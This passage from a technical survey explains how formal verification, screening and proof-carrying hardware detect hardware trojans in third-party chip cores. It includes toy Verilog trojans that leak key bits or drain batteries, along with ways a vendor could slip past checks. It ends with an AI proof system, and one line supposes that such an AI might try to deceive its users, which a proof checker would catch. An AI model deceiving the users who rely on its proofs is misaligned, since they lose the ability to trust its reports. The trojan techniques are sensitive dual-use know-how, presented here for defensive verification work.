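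When the two designs store their state differently, the pairing fails and the tool has to compare sequences of cycles instead. The Virginia Tech thesis deals with this harder problem.

Wide arithmetic circuits are also difficult for SAT solvers. Guo and colleagues describe a method that turns each gate into a polynomial and checks whether the whole circuit reduces to its specification. Take a half adder, which adds two bits a and b and should satisfy 2·carry + sum = a + b. The second version below has a trojan that suppresses the carry when a trigger t is 1:

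```
honest:       carry = ab          sum = a + b - 2ab
              2*carry + sum - a - b  =  0

with trojan:  carry = ab(1 - t)   sum = a + b - 2ab
              2*carry + sum - a - b  =  -2abt
```

A remainder of zero proves the circuit correct. The remainder for the second circuit also contains the trigger. *Trojan Localization using Symbolic Algebra*, by Farahmandi, Huang and Mishra, uses polynomials extracted from the gates to locate malicious changes. According to Guo and colleagues, the method handles multipliers of a type used in cryptography, up to 163 bits, in a few hours.

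All of this needs a trusted reference. A company that hires a contractor to modify its design, for example by adding scan chains, can use its original design. The buyer of an IP core usually has no reference, since the vendor wrote the only version. For a published standard such as AES, the buyer can write one, but the comparison is much harder if the core doesn't match it cycle by cycle.

*Detection of Hardware Trojans in Third-Party Intellectual Property Using Untrusted Modules* proposes comparing two similar untrusted designs. This exposes a trojan that is in only one of them, but not one that both suppliers inserted. A buyer can also compare a design with a second copy of itself, which needs no other supplier.

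### Screening methods

Screening methods look for parts of a design that resemble a trojan, without proving anything about the design's behaviour. They are often fast, and some would flag version A, which bounded model checking from reset can't reach. But a design that passes may still contain a trojan that doesn't look suspicious by the method's criteria.

Unused circuit identification flags code that the tests never exercised. In version A, it would flag the line that uses `fire`, because `fire` is never 1 in a short simulation.

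The FANCI method measures how strongly each wire depends on its inputs. In version A, changing one bit of the counter changes `fire` only when the other 31 bits are all 1, which is true of about one in two billion combinations. FANCI flags wires that depend this weakly on their inputs. VeriTrust flags gates that the design's functional inputs don't appear to drive. Three of VeriTrust's creators later built trojans that evade both methods by spreading the trigger over several cycles and mixing it with ordinary logic. The nine trojans in the register experiment by Vedula and colleagues were of this kind, and neither method found any of them.

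Machine-learning detectors combine many such measurements. Xiao and colleagues used 36 for each gate. Thirteen describe its connections, such as the number of inputs and the distance to the nearest flip-flop. Sixteen give the type of gate, and seven describe how often its signals change in a random simulation. On host designs with no version in the training data, a random forest found 39 percent of the trojan gates on average, and the boosted-tree detector found 55 percent. The seven activity measurements were almost useless alone. Detectors that used only those scored about 0.06 out of 1 on new hosts.

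*ADVERSARIAL* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2026) describes a tool that needs no labelled examples. It rewrites the netlist using only AND gates and inversions, learns which connection patterns are common in that design, and ranks the gates by how unusual their connections are, so that an engineer can inspect the most unusual ones first. It ran on netlists of up to 9.87 million nodes, far more than any property check described above. Every design has a most unusual gate, so the ranking alone doesn't show whether there is a trojan. The method also covers only trojans whose triggers have rare structure.

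### The ICCAD 2025 contest

Cadence set a problem on trojan detection for the 2025 CAD Contest at ICCAD, an international competition in chip-design software. Teams received synthesised netlists without a golden model and had to decide whether each contained a trojan and, if so, which gates belonged to it. They knew the RTL of all ten possible trojans in advance, eight from Trust-Hub and two from industrial designs. They also had 30 labelled netlists to learn from. The final test used 60 others, 40 with a trojan and 20 without.

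The five best teams scored an average of 0.886 out of 1 for locating the trojan gates. They were right on only 70 percent of the 20 clean designs, raising false alarms on about six.

A follow-up study, *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026), did better without machine learning. Its program, LoRD, uses hand-written rules to search for the shape each known trojan takes after synthesis, such as a chain of flip-flops with feedback. LoRD identified all 40 designs with a trojan, scored 0.957 for locating the gates and classified 19 of the 20 clean designs correctly, all in under a minute. The one false alarm was on a netlist that every contest team had also flagged. A language model that the researchers trained on the same public examples scored only 0.254 for locating the gates.

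The contest had already disclosed which of the 60 netlists contained trojans, so this was not a blind test, although the researchers say they set the rules' thresholds using only the public examples. A bigger limit is that LoRD searches for ten known trojans and would have no rule for one with a different structure. Several rules also depend on the wires of one bus sharing a name, which a vendor can change without affecting the circuit. When LoRD finds nothing, the buyer learns only that no part of the netlist matches its rules. A proof that the key never changes `ready` would rule out every trojan that leaks the key through that pin, including unknown ones.

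## Comparing two copies of an accelerator to expose a dormant trojan

Each property described so far names something to protect, such as a pin, a register or a result, and a buyer who doesn't think of the right one misses the trojan. The method of Duque Antón and colleagues doesn't require the buyer to name anything. It gives two copies of a design the same inputs but lets the solver choose a different history for each. The trigger may have fired in one copy while the trojan is still dormant in the other, and the copies then diverge if the payload changes anything.

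This check gives the two copies the same key but different histories, whereas the noninterference check varied the key and kept the history the same. The solver only checks that the two outputs agree, so the buyer again needs no golden model, and nobody has to specify the correct output.

### Starting from any state

The method relies on interval property checking, which Siemens developed in the 1990s. An interval property states that if certain conditions hold within a short window of clock cycles, certain others must also hold. The window starts in a symbolic state instead of at reset, so a successful proof holds however long the chip has been running (Kunz, Stoffel and colleagues, *Formal Security Verification of Hardware*, 2023).

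As with induction, the engineer may have to add invariants to remove false alarms, but the technique has worked on large industrial designs. Kunz and colleagues report that engineers used it on large parts of Infineon's TriCore, a car processor with more than 130,000 lines of Verilog, and proved almost every property within a few minutes.

Writing the properties takes much longer. In industrial case studies, one engineer covered about 2,000 lines of RTL per month when the properties had to describe the full behaviour. The two-copy check avoids this work because a program can generate its properties from the structure of the design:

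```
assume  in cycle t:    the inputs of both copies are equal
prove   in cycle t+1:  layer 1 is equal in both copies
        in cycle t+2:  layer 2 is equal in both copies
        ...
        in cycle t+n:  layer n is equal in both copies
```

Layer k contains the registers and outputs that an input can reach in k cycles but no sooner. The solver chooses everything else about the two starting states.

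### Accelerators without a memory of earlier jobs

The property makes sense only for a block whose results don't depend on its past. *A-QED Verification of Hardware Accelerators* (Singh, Lonsing and colleagues, 2020) defines an accelerator as non-interfering if its result for a given input is independent of earlier and later inputs. Formally, whenever the i-th and k-th valid inputs request the same operation on the same data, the i-th and k-th valid outputs must be equal.

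A non-interfering accelerator can still contain thousands of registers and take many cycles per result. An AES core that receives a key and a plaintext together and encrypts each block separately is non-interfering. If the core mixes each ciphertext into the next plaintext, as some encryption modes do, it is interfering, and two copies with different histories will produce different outputs for the same input even though neither contains a trojan.

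### One small proof per layer

Duque Antón and colleagues split the large property into proofs that each cover a single clock cycle:

1. Trace the code to find layer 1, the registers and outputs that the inputs reach within one cycle.
2. Prove that equal inputs give equal values in layer 1. This is the init property.
3. Find the next layer, and prove that if layer k is equal in both copies, layer k+1 is equal one cycle later. This is a fanout property.
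4. Repeat step 3 until no new registers or outputs turn up.
5. List every register and output that belongs to no layer. If the list is empty, report the design as secure.

If a proof fails, the procedure stops and returns a counterexample that shows which register or output differs between the copies. The number of proofs depends on how many layers of registers the design has, so a counter that takes a century to reach its trigger value adds no more proofs than one that takes a second.

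The paper's theorem is that the large property fails if and only if at least one of the small ones fails. The important direction is that a trojan that violates the large property must also violate a small one. This follows from chaining the small properties. Equal inputs in cycle t make layer 1 equal in both copies in cycle t+1. The first fanout property then makes layer 2 equal in cycle t+2, whatever the rest of the state contains, and so on up to layer n.

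The other half is not true of every design. Consider these three registers:

```
always @(posedge clk) begin
  a <= in;       // layer 1
  x <= 0;        // no input reaches x
  z <= a ^ x;    // layer 2
end
```

In the large property, x may start at different values in the two copies, but it is 0 in both by cycle t+1, so z agrees in cycle t+2 and the property holds. The small proof for layer 2 starts in an arbitrary state, so the solver can set x to 0 in one copy and 1 in the other, and the proof fails. Splitting the property can therefore cause an extra false alarm, but it can't hide a trojan.

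### The running example

In version A, the inputs are `data` and `key`, not counting the clock and reset signals. Both outputs respond within the same cycle, so we compare them then. We assume for now that `done` is equal in both copies.

The init property fails immediately. The solver sets the counter to all ones in the first copy and to zero in the second, and picks a key whose bit 0 is 1 while `done` is 0. The first copy then outputs 1 on the ready pin and the second outputs 0. The procedure compares every output, so the engineer does not have to suspect the ready pin beforehand.

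Version B, which passed most of the noninterference checks, fails just as quickly. With data 1 and key 0, the triggered copy outputs 0 and the dormant one outputs 1. The two rewritten forms of version B, which defeated the declared exception and the taint check, behave the same as the original, so they fail with the same values. A trojan that holds the ready pin at 0 forever, or that outputs zeros in place of the result, also makes the copies diverge.

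The counter itself belongs to no layer, because neither `data` nor `key` reaches it. That matters if the payload stays away from the pins too. Suppose the attacker restores the honest ready signal and uses the counter to drain a battery:

```
always @(posedge clk)
  if (count[31]) waste <= ~waste;   // 1,024 idle registers
```

Now every equality proof succeeds, since no layer contains `count` or `waste`. Only the list in step 5 exposes them.

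The attacker might try to keep the counter off that list by connecting it to an input without changing its behaviour, for example by adding `data & ~data`, which is always zero. But tracing the code then puts the counter in layer 1, and the init property fails when the solver starts the two counters at different values.

### Does the argument cover every sequential trojan?

Duque Antón and colleagues claim to detect every sequential trojan in a non-interfering accelerator. Their argument depends on what the payload affects. If it affects a register or output that an input can reach, an equality proof fails. If it affects only registers or outputs that no input can reach, they appear on the coverage list. If it affects no register or output, the researchers argue that it has no security-critical effect visible at the RTL.

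A clean result establishes that every signal in layer k depends only on the inputs from k cycles earlier, and that no register lies outside the layers. A trojan that counts encryptions or waits for a long series of plaintexts has to store its progress. Whatever the payload is, that storage either makes an equality proof fail or appears on the list of registers outside the layers.

A trojan that reacts to a single input stores no state, so comparing two copies misses it. If the ready pin shows key bit 0 whenever `data` is A5, both copies do so at the same moment and the check passes. The paper excludes these trojans on the grounds that other methods already detect them. The exclusion matters for a real cipher, because an attacker who can submit plaintexts can send the one 128-bit value that fires the trigger, while random tests would almost never hit it. The buyer therefore needs a second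 check, such as taint tracking on the ready pin or a comparison with the AES standard. Neither has to search through long input sequences, because a single input causes the leak.

The method detects a circuit that leaks data through power consumption or radio emission, provided the circuit contains a register or drives an output, but it doesn't model these physical side channels themselves. Kunz and colleagues, from the same research group, call it speculative whether formal verification can become a general way to detect physical leaks. The trojan check is easier because it only has to find a register whose contents depend on the past.

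But a payload can do without registers. Suppose `first` and `second` are ordinary pipeline registers that hold the latest input and the one before it:

```
wire hit  = (first == 8'hA5) && (second == 8'h3C);
wire burn = hit & key[0];    // switches thousands of idle gates
```

When the input 3C is followed by A5, key bit 0 decides whether the idle gates switch, and an attacker can read the bit from the power consumption. This is a sequential trojan, since its trigger needs two inputs in the right order. The proofs for `first` and `second` correctly succeed, and no property covers `burn` because it is neither a register nor an output. The paper's third case treats such a payload as harmless, which is wrong here because the payload leaks a key bit. A synthesis tool would normally delete gates whose results are never used, so the vendor must add an instruction to keep them. An engineer can search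 for such instructions and add the marked wires to the list of outputs to compare.

### False alarms and the risk in clearing them

Trojan-free designs also keep state. Many ciphers load the key into a register once and use it for thousands of blocks of data. The solver can then give the two copies different keys, which makes their ciphertexts differ. Likewise, if `done` in the toy block came from a counter that tracks a job's progress, one copy could be halfway through while the other had finished.

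The two copies' registers can disagree even when the accelerator is non-interfering by the definition. Singh and colleagues describe a design in which a controller sends inputs in turn to four buffers, each with its own execution unit. A correct version gives the same result whichever buffer an input goes through. In the two-copy check, however, the controllers may start at different positions, so the same input lands in different buffers and the registers differ.

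To clear an alarm, the engineer finds the signal that caused the difference and adds the assumption that it is equal in both copies. Duque Antón and colleagues allow this in two situations. In one, another of the small proofs has already established that the signal is equal, and the procedure took the proofs in an unhelpful order. In the other, the signal does depend on earlier computations, but the engineer has inspected the counterexample and concluded that it isn't part of a trojan.

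Either step can hide a trojan. Suppose the attacker stores `hit` from the last example in a register and uses it to corrupt the result. The register belongs to layer 2, and its proof fails because the solver can choose different values of `second` for the two copies. But `second` has passed its own proof, so an engineer who applies the first rule mechanically will assume that it is equal in both copies. Both copies then have the same two inputs, so `hit` is also equal and the register's proof passes. In a pipeline that starts a new job every cycle, no signal should combine two successive inputs, so the engineer should find out why `hit` does before adding the assumption.

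Configuration registers carry a similar risk. If the engineer assumes that a 32-bit control register is equal in both copies, a trojan triggered by one of its spare bits is active in both or dormant in both, so comparing the copies does not expose it. It is safer to assume equality only for the bits that the datasheet explains, and to prove separately that the register changes only through permitted writes, as in the register checks by Vedula and colleagues.

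The coverage list needs the same judgement, because a trojan-free block may contain a watchdog timer or a cycle counter that no input reaches. *Bomberman*, a defence against time-triggered trojans, defines their triggers as circuits that step through a sequence of values without repeating any or reaching all of them. The 32-bit counter in version A fits this definition in any test of practical length, but a small counter that has wrapped around several times during testing does not.

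### Results on 28 Trust-Hub designs

Duque Antón and colleagues tried the method on all the accelerators in the Trust-Hub collection except three with combinational trojans. That left 25 AES designs and three RSA designs, and the method exposed the trojan in every one:

| Payload | Designs | What exposed the trojan |
|---|---|---|
| Leak through power consumption | 12 | Init property |
| Leak through leakage current | 3 | Init property |
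| Leak through a radio signal | 3 | Init property |
| Leak through output pins | 2 | Init property |
| Denial of service by draining the battery | 4 | Init property in three, coverage list in one |
| Flipped ciphertext bits | 4 | Fanout properties |

Sixteen of the trojans activate after a series of plaintexts. The others count encryptions, clock cycles or particular values. Each proof ran in one to three seconds on a desktop processor and used less than 1 gigabyte of memory. The proofs were run with a commercial tool from Siemens EDA, which also helped to fund the work. AES-T1200, which the register checks in the previous section could not detect because of its 128-bit counter, failed the init property like most of the others.

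AES-T1900 is the only design whose trojan only the coverage list revealed. Its trigger runs independently of the inputs, and its payload drains the battery without affecting any signal the inputs can reach, as in the `waste` example. Every equality proof succeeded, so an engineer who skipped the coverage check would have declared the core free of trojans.

AES-T2500 shows the benefit of checking the later layers. A 4-bit counter starts at reset, and when its top bit is 1, the trojan flips the lowest bit of the ciphertext. The 21st fanout property, which compares the ciphertexts, failed because they differed in exactly that bit. Detecting this trojan doesn't show that the method can find stealthy ones, though, because the top bit of such a counter becomes 1 after eight cycles and an ordinary test would soon reveal the wrong ciphertexts.

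For four of the designs, the table of triggers differs from the one Hu and colleagues gave in 2016. They listed AES-T100 as always on, and AES-T400, AES-T1000 and RSA-T200 as triggered by a single input. The later paper lists all four as triggered by plaintext sequences. If the earlier labels are right, the trigger is active in both copies whenever they receive the same input, so something other than the trigger must have made the copies diverge. The most likely cause is a payload register that keeps old values. In AES-T1400, for example, the counterexample showed different contents in the shift registers that leak the key.

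Unlike most of the experiments described so far, this one also included clean designs. Trust-Hub supplies a trojan-free version of each AES benchmark, and all of them passed without false alarms. At the reported speed, the 22 or so proofs for such a core take about a minute. No clean RSA designs were available, so the team removed the trojans by hand and proved the resulting designs clean after clearing two false alarms. These proofs rule out sequential trojans of the kind covered, but only for a few small cores with very regular structures.

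The team also tried RS232-T2400, a serial port with more complicated control logic. A fanout property exposed the trojan, but the team also got three false alarms on this small block. The engineers cleared some by reordering the proofs and others by judging the behaviour harmless. Duque Antón and colleagues left interfering blocks such as processors to future work.

### Processors and other interfering blocks

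A processor's next result depends on everything its program has done so far, so two copies with unrelated histories will disagree all the time. Ganesan, Lonsing and colleagues (2021), in *Effective Pre-Silicon Verification of Processor Cores*, had already found a way around this that uses one copy of the processor and runs each instruction twice. They divide the registers into two halves that start with equal values. For every instruction on the first half, the processor also executes a duplicate on the second half, and at the end the halves must agree:

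```
R1  <- R1 + 2       // original
R17 <- R17 + 2      // duplicate
check: R1 == R17
```

Suppose a trojan cancels one instruction when a 128-bit counter is full. The solver starts the counter just below its maximum, so the trojan cancels one of the two additions and the registers differ. Monitoring circuits, present only during verification, make sure the check begins in a state where the halves should agree.

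The team inserted 156 trojans into a simple processor and 195 into a more complex one that executes instructions out of order. The method found all of them, within five minutes on the simple processor and two hours on the complex one, and raised no false alarms. When the search started from a fixed state instead, it found 15 percent of the trojans in the simple processor and 9 percent in the complex one. The team built the trojans itself, though it followed scenarios from the research literature. The method looks only for changes to registers or memory visible to software, so it would miss a trojan that leaks a key by radio without changing the program's results.

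Ganesan and colleagues also show that comparing two copies can miss a fault when the copies share too much state. The earlier method S²QED, from *Symbolic Quick Error Detection Using Symbolic Initial State for Pre-Silicon Verification*, starts two copies of the processor with matching register values. A fault that corrupts the next write whenever every register contains -1 would occur in both copies or in neither, so their results would still match. An attacker could use such a condition as a trojan's trigger.

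*VeriCHERI* (Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues, 2024) also uses symbolic starting states, but to check whether a processor's hardware memory protection can be bypassed, including through timing. The CHERIoT project (2024), which developed one of the tested processors, reports that the method needs only four properties and that each run on the CHERIoT Ibex core took between a few seconds and 31 minutes. Those runs include proofs that the repaired design is secure. The flaws in the original design were accidental, so the result shows that such proofs can succeed on a small processor, but not how well they would work against a hidden trigger. *G-QED* (Chattopadhyay, Devarajegowda and colleagues, 2023) generalises the consistency check of Singh and colleagues to accelerators whose results depend on earlier inputs.

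In *Reliable Hardware Trojan Detection for RISC-V Processors using Formal Verification and Automation*, Chuah, Appold and Leinmüller return to written properties, with a set meant to catch any trojan that modifies the program counter, wherever in a RISC-V processor the attacker inserts it. Some of the properties describe what the processor should do, and others check that signals are connected as intended. The model checker completed every proof in under 24 hours. *Reliable Hardware Trojan Detection for RISC-V Processors using Formal Verification* (Appold, 2026) describes how the team built a generic model of a trojan and proved that the properties detect it, to show that the set has no gaps. The guarantee covers only the program counter, so detecting a trojan that corrupts data or leaks a key without changing that register requires other properties.

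## Proof-carrying hardware

In the checks described so far, the buyer chooses properties, finds invariants and clears false alarms in a design that someone else wrote. In proof-carrying hardware, the vendor does this work and delivers a formal proof with the design. The buyer then runs a program that checks the proof.

Proof-carrying hardware is based on proof-carrying code, which Necula proposed for software in 1997. The customer sets a safety policy, and an untrusted developer proves that a program obeys it and ships the proof inside the program file. The customer checks the proof before running the program. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, which can take weeks of wrong turns, because the customer only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. The method works even if the developer is dishonest, because a faulty proof fails the check.

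### Equivalence proofs for FPGA modules

Drzevitzky, Kastens and Platzner brought the idea to hardware in 2009, for field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs). An FPGA is a chip that its owner can rewire after manufacture by loading a configuration file called a bitstream. Some systems load new modules while running, which leaves little time to examine a module from an unknown supplier.

The survey by Guo and colleagues describes the method, in which the vendor uses a SAT solver to show that the module's implementation matches its specification for every input. The solver records the steps as a resolution proof, which the vendor packs into the bitstream.

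A resolution proof uses a single rule: from "x or A" and "not x or B", conclude "A or B". Suppose the specification and the implementation are both inverters with input a, and their outputs are f and g. Lines 1 to 4 below describe the inverters, and lines 5 and 6 say that the outputs differ:

```
given                        derived
1.  f or a                   7.   g or not a       from 2 and 5
2.  not f or not a           8.   not a            from 4 and 7
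3.  g or a                   9.   not g or a       from 1 and 6
4.  not g or not a           10.  a                from 3 and 9
5.  f or g                   11.  contradiction    from 8 and 10
6.  not f or not g
```

The contradiction shows that the outputs can't differ. The checker confirms five small steps, regardless of how the solver found them. The proof for a real module is far longer, but each step is just as easy to check.

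The buyer has to derive lines 1 to 6 from the delivered bitstream and the specification, because a vendor who supplied those lines could describe a harmless circuit that isn't in the bitstream. The buyer and vendor therefore need to agree beforehand on the bitstream format and on how to turn a circuit into a formula. Guo and colleagues list both among the terms of the agreement.

This form of proof-carrying hardware needs a complete specification to compare the design with, and the buyer of a proprietary core usually has none. If the buyer has one, the proof excludes both versions of the running example, because their outputs differ from the specification when the counter is all ones. Guo and colleagues point out that the vendor and the customer don't exchange security properties, such as "the key never reaches this pin".

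A later variant puts the checker on the chip. In *Runtime SoC Trust Verification using Integrated Symbolic Execution and Solver*, Guo, He and Jin divide an untrusted circuit into segments and add a trusted circuit that contains a SAT solver. Before a segment runs for the first time, the solver checks a formula for that segment, and the trusted circuit locks the segment if the check fails. They tested this on RS232-T100, a Trust-Hub serial port with a trojan that holds the output at zero. The solver took 7,873 clock cycles (about 16 microseconds) to accept the clean segment and 4.7 billion cycles (about nine seconds) to reject the one with the trojan.

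The scheme has two weaknesses as evidence against trojans. First, the untrusted manufacturer supplies the formula, which may not match the circuit it built. Second, the solver accepts a segment if the combined formula for the circuit and the property has a solution. This shows only that some behaviour of the segment obeys the property, while a proof would have to show that no behaviour violates it.

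### Security theorems for purchased cores

Love, Jin and Makris adapted the idea to IP cores in *Proof-Carrying Hardware Intellectual Property* (2011). In their scheme, the vendor proves that the core has certain security properties but need not prove that it matches a complete specification. The properties limit what the core may do and leave its implementation to the vendor. Bidmeshki and Makris give an example for a processor in *Steps Toward Automated Proof-Carrying Hardware Intellectual Property (PCHIP) Framework*: each instruction may access only the memory locations specified in its own fields.

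The vendor writes the proofs in Coq (now called Rocq), a proof assistant. An engineer works out the argument in Coq, and the program checks every step. The exchange goes as follows:

1. The buyer gives the vendor a functional specification and a set of security properties in ordinary language, and the two agree on the properties.
2. The vendor writes the core in Verilog or VHDL as usual.
3. The vendor translates that code into Coq's logical language.
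4. The vendor states each property as a theorem about the translated code and proves it.
5. The vendor delivers the source code, the theorems and the proofs.
6. The buyer translates the source code and the properties again, and runs Coq's checker on the vendor's proofs.

The buyer has to repeat the translation because otherwise the vendor could prove the theorems for a clean core and deliver a different one. The last step, checking the proof, is automatic and either passes or fails. In Coq, a proof is code and the theorem is its type, so Coq checks a proof much as a compiler checks a program for type errors, such as adding a number to a word.

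Love and colleagues demonstrated the exchange on a simple case by writing two different circuits for the same purchase and proving that both met the agreed properties.

### The theorem for the running example

For the toy block, the buyer might ask for the property "changing the key never changes `ready`". The translated code describes each signal as a function of t, the number of clock cycles since reset. In simplified notation:

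```
count 0       =  0
count (t+1)   =  (count t + 1) mod 2^32

ready key t   =  done t                                          honest block
ready key t   =  if count t = 2^32 - 1 then key[0] else done t   version A

Theorem no_leak:
  for all t, key1, key2:   ready key1 t = ready key2 t
```

The `done` signal doesn't depend on the key. The proof for the trojan-free block takes one step. Replacing `ready` with its definition turns both sides of the equation into `done t`.

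For version A, the proof splits into two cases. While the counter is below its maximum, both sides are again `done t`. In the cycle when it reaches the maximum, the vendor would have to prove that bit 0 is the same in any two keys, which is false. The vendor can't rule this cycle out, because by the definition of `count` it occurs at t = 4,294,967,295. Therefore no proof exists. Establishing this doesn't require unrolling four billion cycles, because t is a variable and the argument covers all its values at once.

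The vendor's knowledge matters more when the proof needs an invariant. For example, the proof for the honest design with the 0-to-9 counter needed the invariant `count <= 9`. In proof-carrying hardware, the vendor states this invariant as a lemma, proves it by induction on t and derives the theorem from it. The buyer doesn't need to find the lemma or understand why the counter exists, and the checker rejects the proof if the lemma is wrong.

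### What the buyer still has to trust

The buyer doesn't have to trust the vendor, its engineers or the tools that found the proof, but does have to trust the proof checker. Many people use checkers such as Coq's for many kinds of proof, so a dishonest vendor has little influence over these checkers.

The translator is a greater risk. If it mistranslates a line of Verilog, the theorem applies to a different circuit from the one the vendor delivered, and a vendor who knows of the error can write a trojan that exploits it. The translator must also interpret the code as the synthesis tool does. This agreement can't be assumed, since the trigger in Krieg's example, AES-T800, behaved differently after synthesis.

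The buyer also needs to know what the proof assumes. Coq lets users declare axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. The vendor of version A could declare as an axiom that the counter never reaches its maximum, and then complete the proof of `no_leak`. Coq can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so the buyer should ask for this list and reject any nonstandard axiom.

Finally, the theorem has to mean what the buyer intended, and the agreed properties may not cover every trojan. In *Scalable SoC Trust Verification using Integrated Theorem Proving and Model Checking*, a paper on processors, Guo, Dutta and colleagues accept that their method doesn't protect against trojans outside the stated properties. But their claim that the absence of a proof indicates malicious logic is too strong, because an honest vendor may run out of time or lack the skill to find a proof. Only a counterexample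 shows that the design violates the property.

### Secrecy labels for cipher cores

Most published work on ciphers gives each signal a sensitivity label, much like a taint bit, and proves in Coq that no secret label reaches an output. According to the survey by Guo and colleagues, an early scheme gave each signal a logic value and a fixed label. Its proofs took less effort, but it couldn't directly handle designs with several stages, where a register holds public data in one cycle and secret data in the next.

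A later scheme updates the labels after every clock cycle. The vendor delivers two lists with the proof. The initial list gives each signal's label at startup, when only inputs such as the key and plaintext are secret. The stable list gives the labels once they have stopped changing. The buyer checks that the initial list marks the right signals as secret, searches the stable list for outputs labeled secret, and then runs the proof checker.

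If the new labels depend only on the old ones and on fixed rules, two identical lists in a row mean that the labels will never change again, so the stable list covers every later cycle. Under such rules, the ready pin in version A would receive the key's label almost immediately, as it does under the coarse taint rules. A trojan-free design with a disabled path from the key to a pin would fail too.

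A cipher's output depends on its key, so some operations have to lower the data's sensitivity label. Under the rule Bidmeshki and Makris describe, sensitive information must pass through a proper declassifying operation before it reaches an output. That operation is the declared place from the discussion of noninterference, and it has the same weakness, since the rewritten form of version B passes the check if the XOR lowers the label.

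Researchers also extended the method from RTL to netlists and used it on scan chains. The survey reports the first formal proof that adding a scan chain to a circuit can violate data secrecy. Engineers insert scan chains after synthesis, so a vendor's proof about the RTL does not cover them. The same work showed that built-in self-test circuits can also leak internal data.

### VeriCoq and other converters

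In the early experiments, people translated the hardware code into Coq by hand. VeriCoq, a tool by Bidmeshki and Makris, does this automatically for most of the Verilog that synthesis tools accept. The vendor and the buyer can both run it, so they work from the same translation.

Their second tool, VeriCoq-IFT, also generates the theorems and proofs for information-flow policies automatically, using information the user adds to the Verilog code in special comments. It passed a genuine AES core and rejected several AES cores with Trust-Hub trojans. It also found that a public DES core, which reuses a single encryption round to save area, had an unintended flaw that could leak sensitive data.

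If the vendor writes those comments, the buyer has to check them, since a key labeled "public" can go anywhere. Because VeriCoq-IFT is automated, a buyer who has the source code can run it without the vendor's help, so the vendor no longer needs to supply a proof with the core for these policies.

Guo, Dutta and colleagues, in *Automatic RTL-to-Formal Code Converter for IP Security Formal Verification*, criticize VeriCoq for flattening the design, which merges all its modules into one. As a result, an engineer can't prove a property of a module once and reuse the proof wherever the module appears. Bidmeshki and Makris were working on a version that preserves the modules.

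Guo and colleagues built their own converter for VHDL, which keeps the modules separate. It first turns the code into rules that each have a condition and an assignment. The counter in the running example would become:

```
reset = 1   ->   count := 0
reset = 0   ->   count := count + 1
```

The converter then writes these rules in a hardware language defined inside Coq. In that language, a wire can be high, low or unknown, and each signal is a function of the clock cycle. An assignment to a wire takes effect in the same cycle, and an assignment to a register takes effect in the next.

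On an AES core with 326 registers and 935 logic gates, the conversion took 1.5 seconds on a desktop computer. Guo and colleagues estimate that people had needed several hours or even days to do such a translation by hand, and had to repeat it after every change to the design. The experiment didn't time the larger job of proving properties of the resulting code.

### Processor cores and help from a model checker

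Processors are harder to verify than ciphers because each instruction can change the state in a different way. In *Toward Trusted 3rd-Party Microprocessor Cores*, Jin and Makris (2017) sort a program's instructions into types, prove a lemma for each type and combine the lemmas into a theorem about the processor running that program, so a program with a thousand additions needs only one lemma about addition.

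Guo and colleagues write that the time to prove a security property in Coq grows exponentially with the size of the design. Model checkers can verify a small block without human help but run out of memory or time on a large one. The team therefore combined the two. An engineer states the main theorem in Coq and breaks it into lemmas, each about a small block at the bottom of the design hierarchy. A commercial model checker from Cadence proves the lemmas, so nobody has to translate the small blocks into Coq or prove anything about them by hand. The engineer then uses the lemmas in Coq to prove the theorem.

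They tried this on LEON3, a 32-bit processor with a seven-stage pipeline. The processor ran a program with a buffer overflow, a bug that lets overlong input overwrite a function's return address. The property to be proved was that nothing writes to the register holding this address between the function's call and its return.

One lemma concerned a procedure that combines a 3-bit window number and a 5-bit register number into an 8-bit address. For inputs 111 and 01111, the result had to be 01111111. The model checker proved this in 0.03 seconds.

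This number is weak evidence that the method scales. The lemma fixes both inputs, so unless the procedure has others, a single simulation would establish the same result. The theorem Guo and colleagues print covers only the first clock cycle, and they wrote similar theorems for the later cycles up to the return. They did the translation by hand and did not report the total effort. The attack in the example comes from software, and they left sophisticated hardware trojans to future work.

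The division of work still makes sense, but the buyer must also trust the model checker, because Coq accepts its results without checking a proof of them. An error in the model checker could lead to a false theorem. Having the model checker output a checkable proof, as the SAT solver does in the FPGA method, would avoid this.

### The labour of writing proofs

Bidmeshki and Makris name three obstacles to wider use. The properties are usually specific to one design and can't be reused for another. Writing the proofs takes knowledge of formal logic that few chip designers have. The work is also tedious and slow, even for an expert.

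Writing a proof can be slow, as experience with software shows. The operating-system kernel seL4 has a machine-checked proof that its code behaves exactly as specified. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) note in *The proof is in the spec* that the kernel has only about 8,700 lines of C, but verifying it took years of expert work. A vendor that releases a new version of a core every few months can't work at that pace.

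AI systems now write such proofs. On October 27, 2026, Harmonic released a version of its AI system Aristotle that verifies Verilog designs and C programs. Harmonic's product page, *Aristotle*, describes the process. A conventional compiler translates the code and any assertions in it into Lean, a proof assistant similar to Coq. Users can also describe a property in plain English, which the AI turns into a theorem. The AI then searches for a proof step by step. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, accepts or rejects each step, and the AI tries something else after a rejection.

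Aristotle marks each property as proved, refuted or unresolved. A proved property comes with a list of the assumptions behind it, and a refuted one comes with a counterexample that the user can run on the original code. As in Necula's proposal, finding a proof is separate from checking it, but here the untrusted author is an AI. If the kernel is correct, it rejects false proofs, even when the AI makes mistakes or tries to deceive its users.

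### Aristotle's results on chip designs

Harmonic's main hardware example is Tensordyne, a company that designs AI chips. Harmonic says Aristotle found bugs "110,000 cycles deep" in Tensordyne's hardest block. If that means clock cycles from reset, the bugs are far deeper than the bounded model checkers in the earlier experiments could unroll, but the trigger in the running example is about 39,000 times as deep as those bugs.

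Jonathan Ko, a verification engineer at Tensordyne, says the company's engineers can now verify state spaces that would be "unthinkable with traditional tools". He calls Aristotle "nearly fire-and-forget" and says it also compares specifications with the RTL and points out ambiguities.

Ko's statement and Harmonic's summary are about bugs and unclear specifications, and neither mentions a security property or a trojan. Harmonic lists safety, liveness and functional properties for Verilog. Noninterference can be written as a safety property of two copies of a design, so the tool should in principle accept it, but the Tensordyne result doesn't show that the tool can prove that a design has no leaks. The report of that result is also a vendor's account of a customer's success, and it omits the size of the block, the amount of computing used and the number of unresolved properties.

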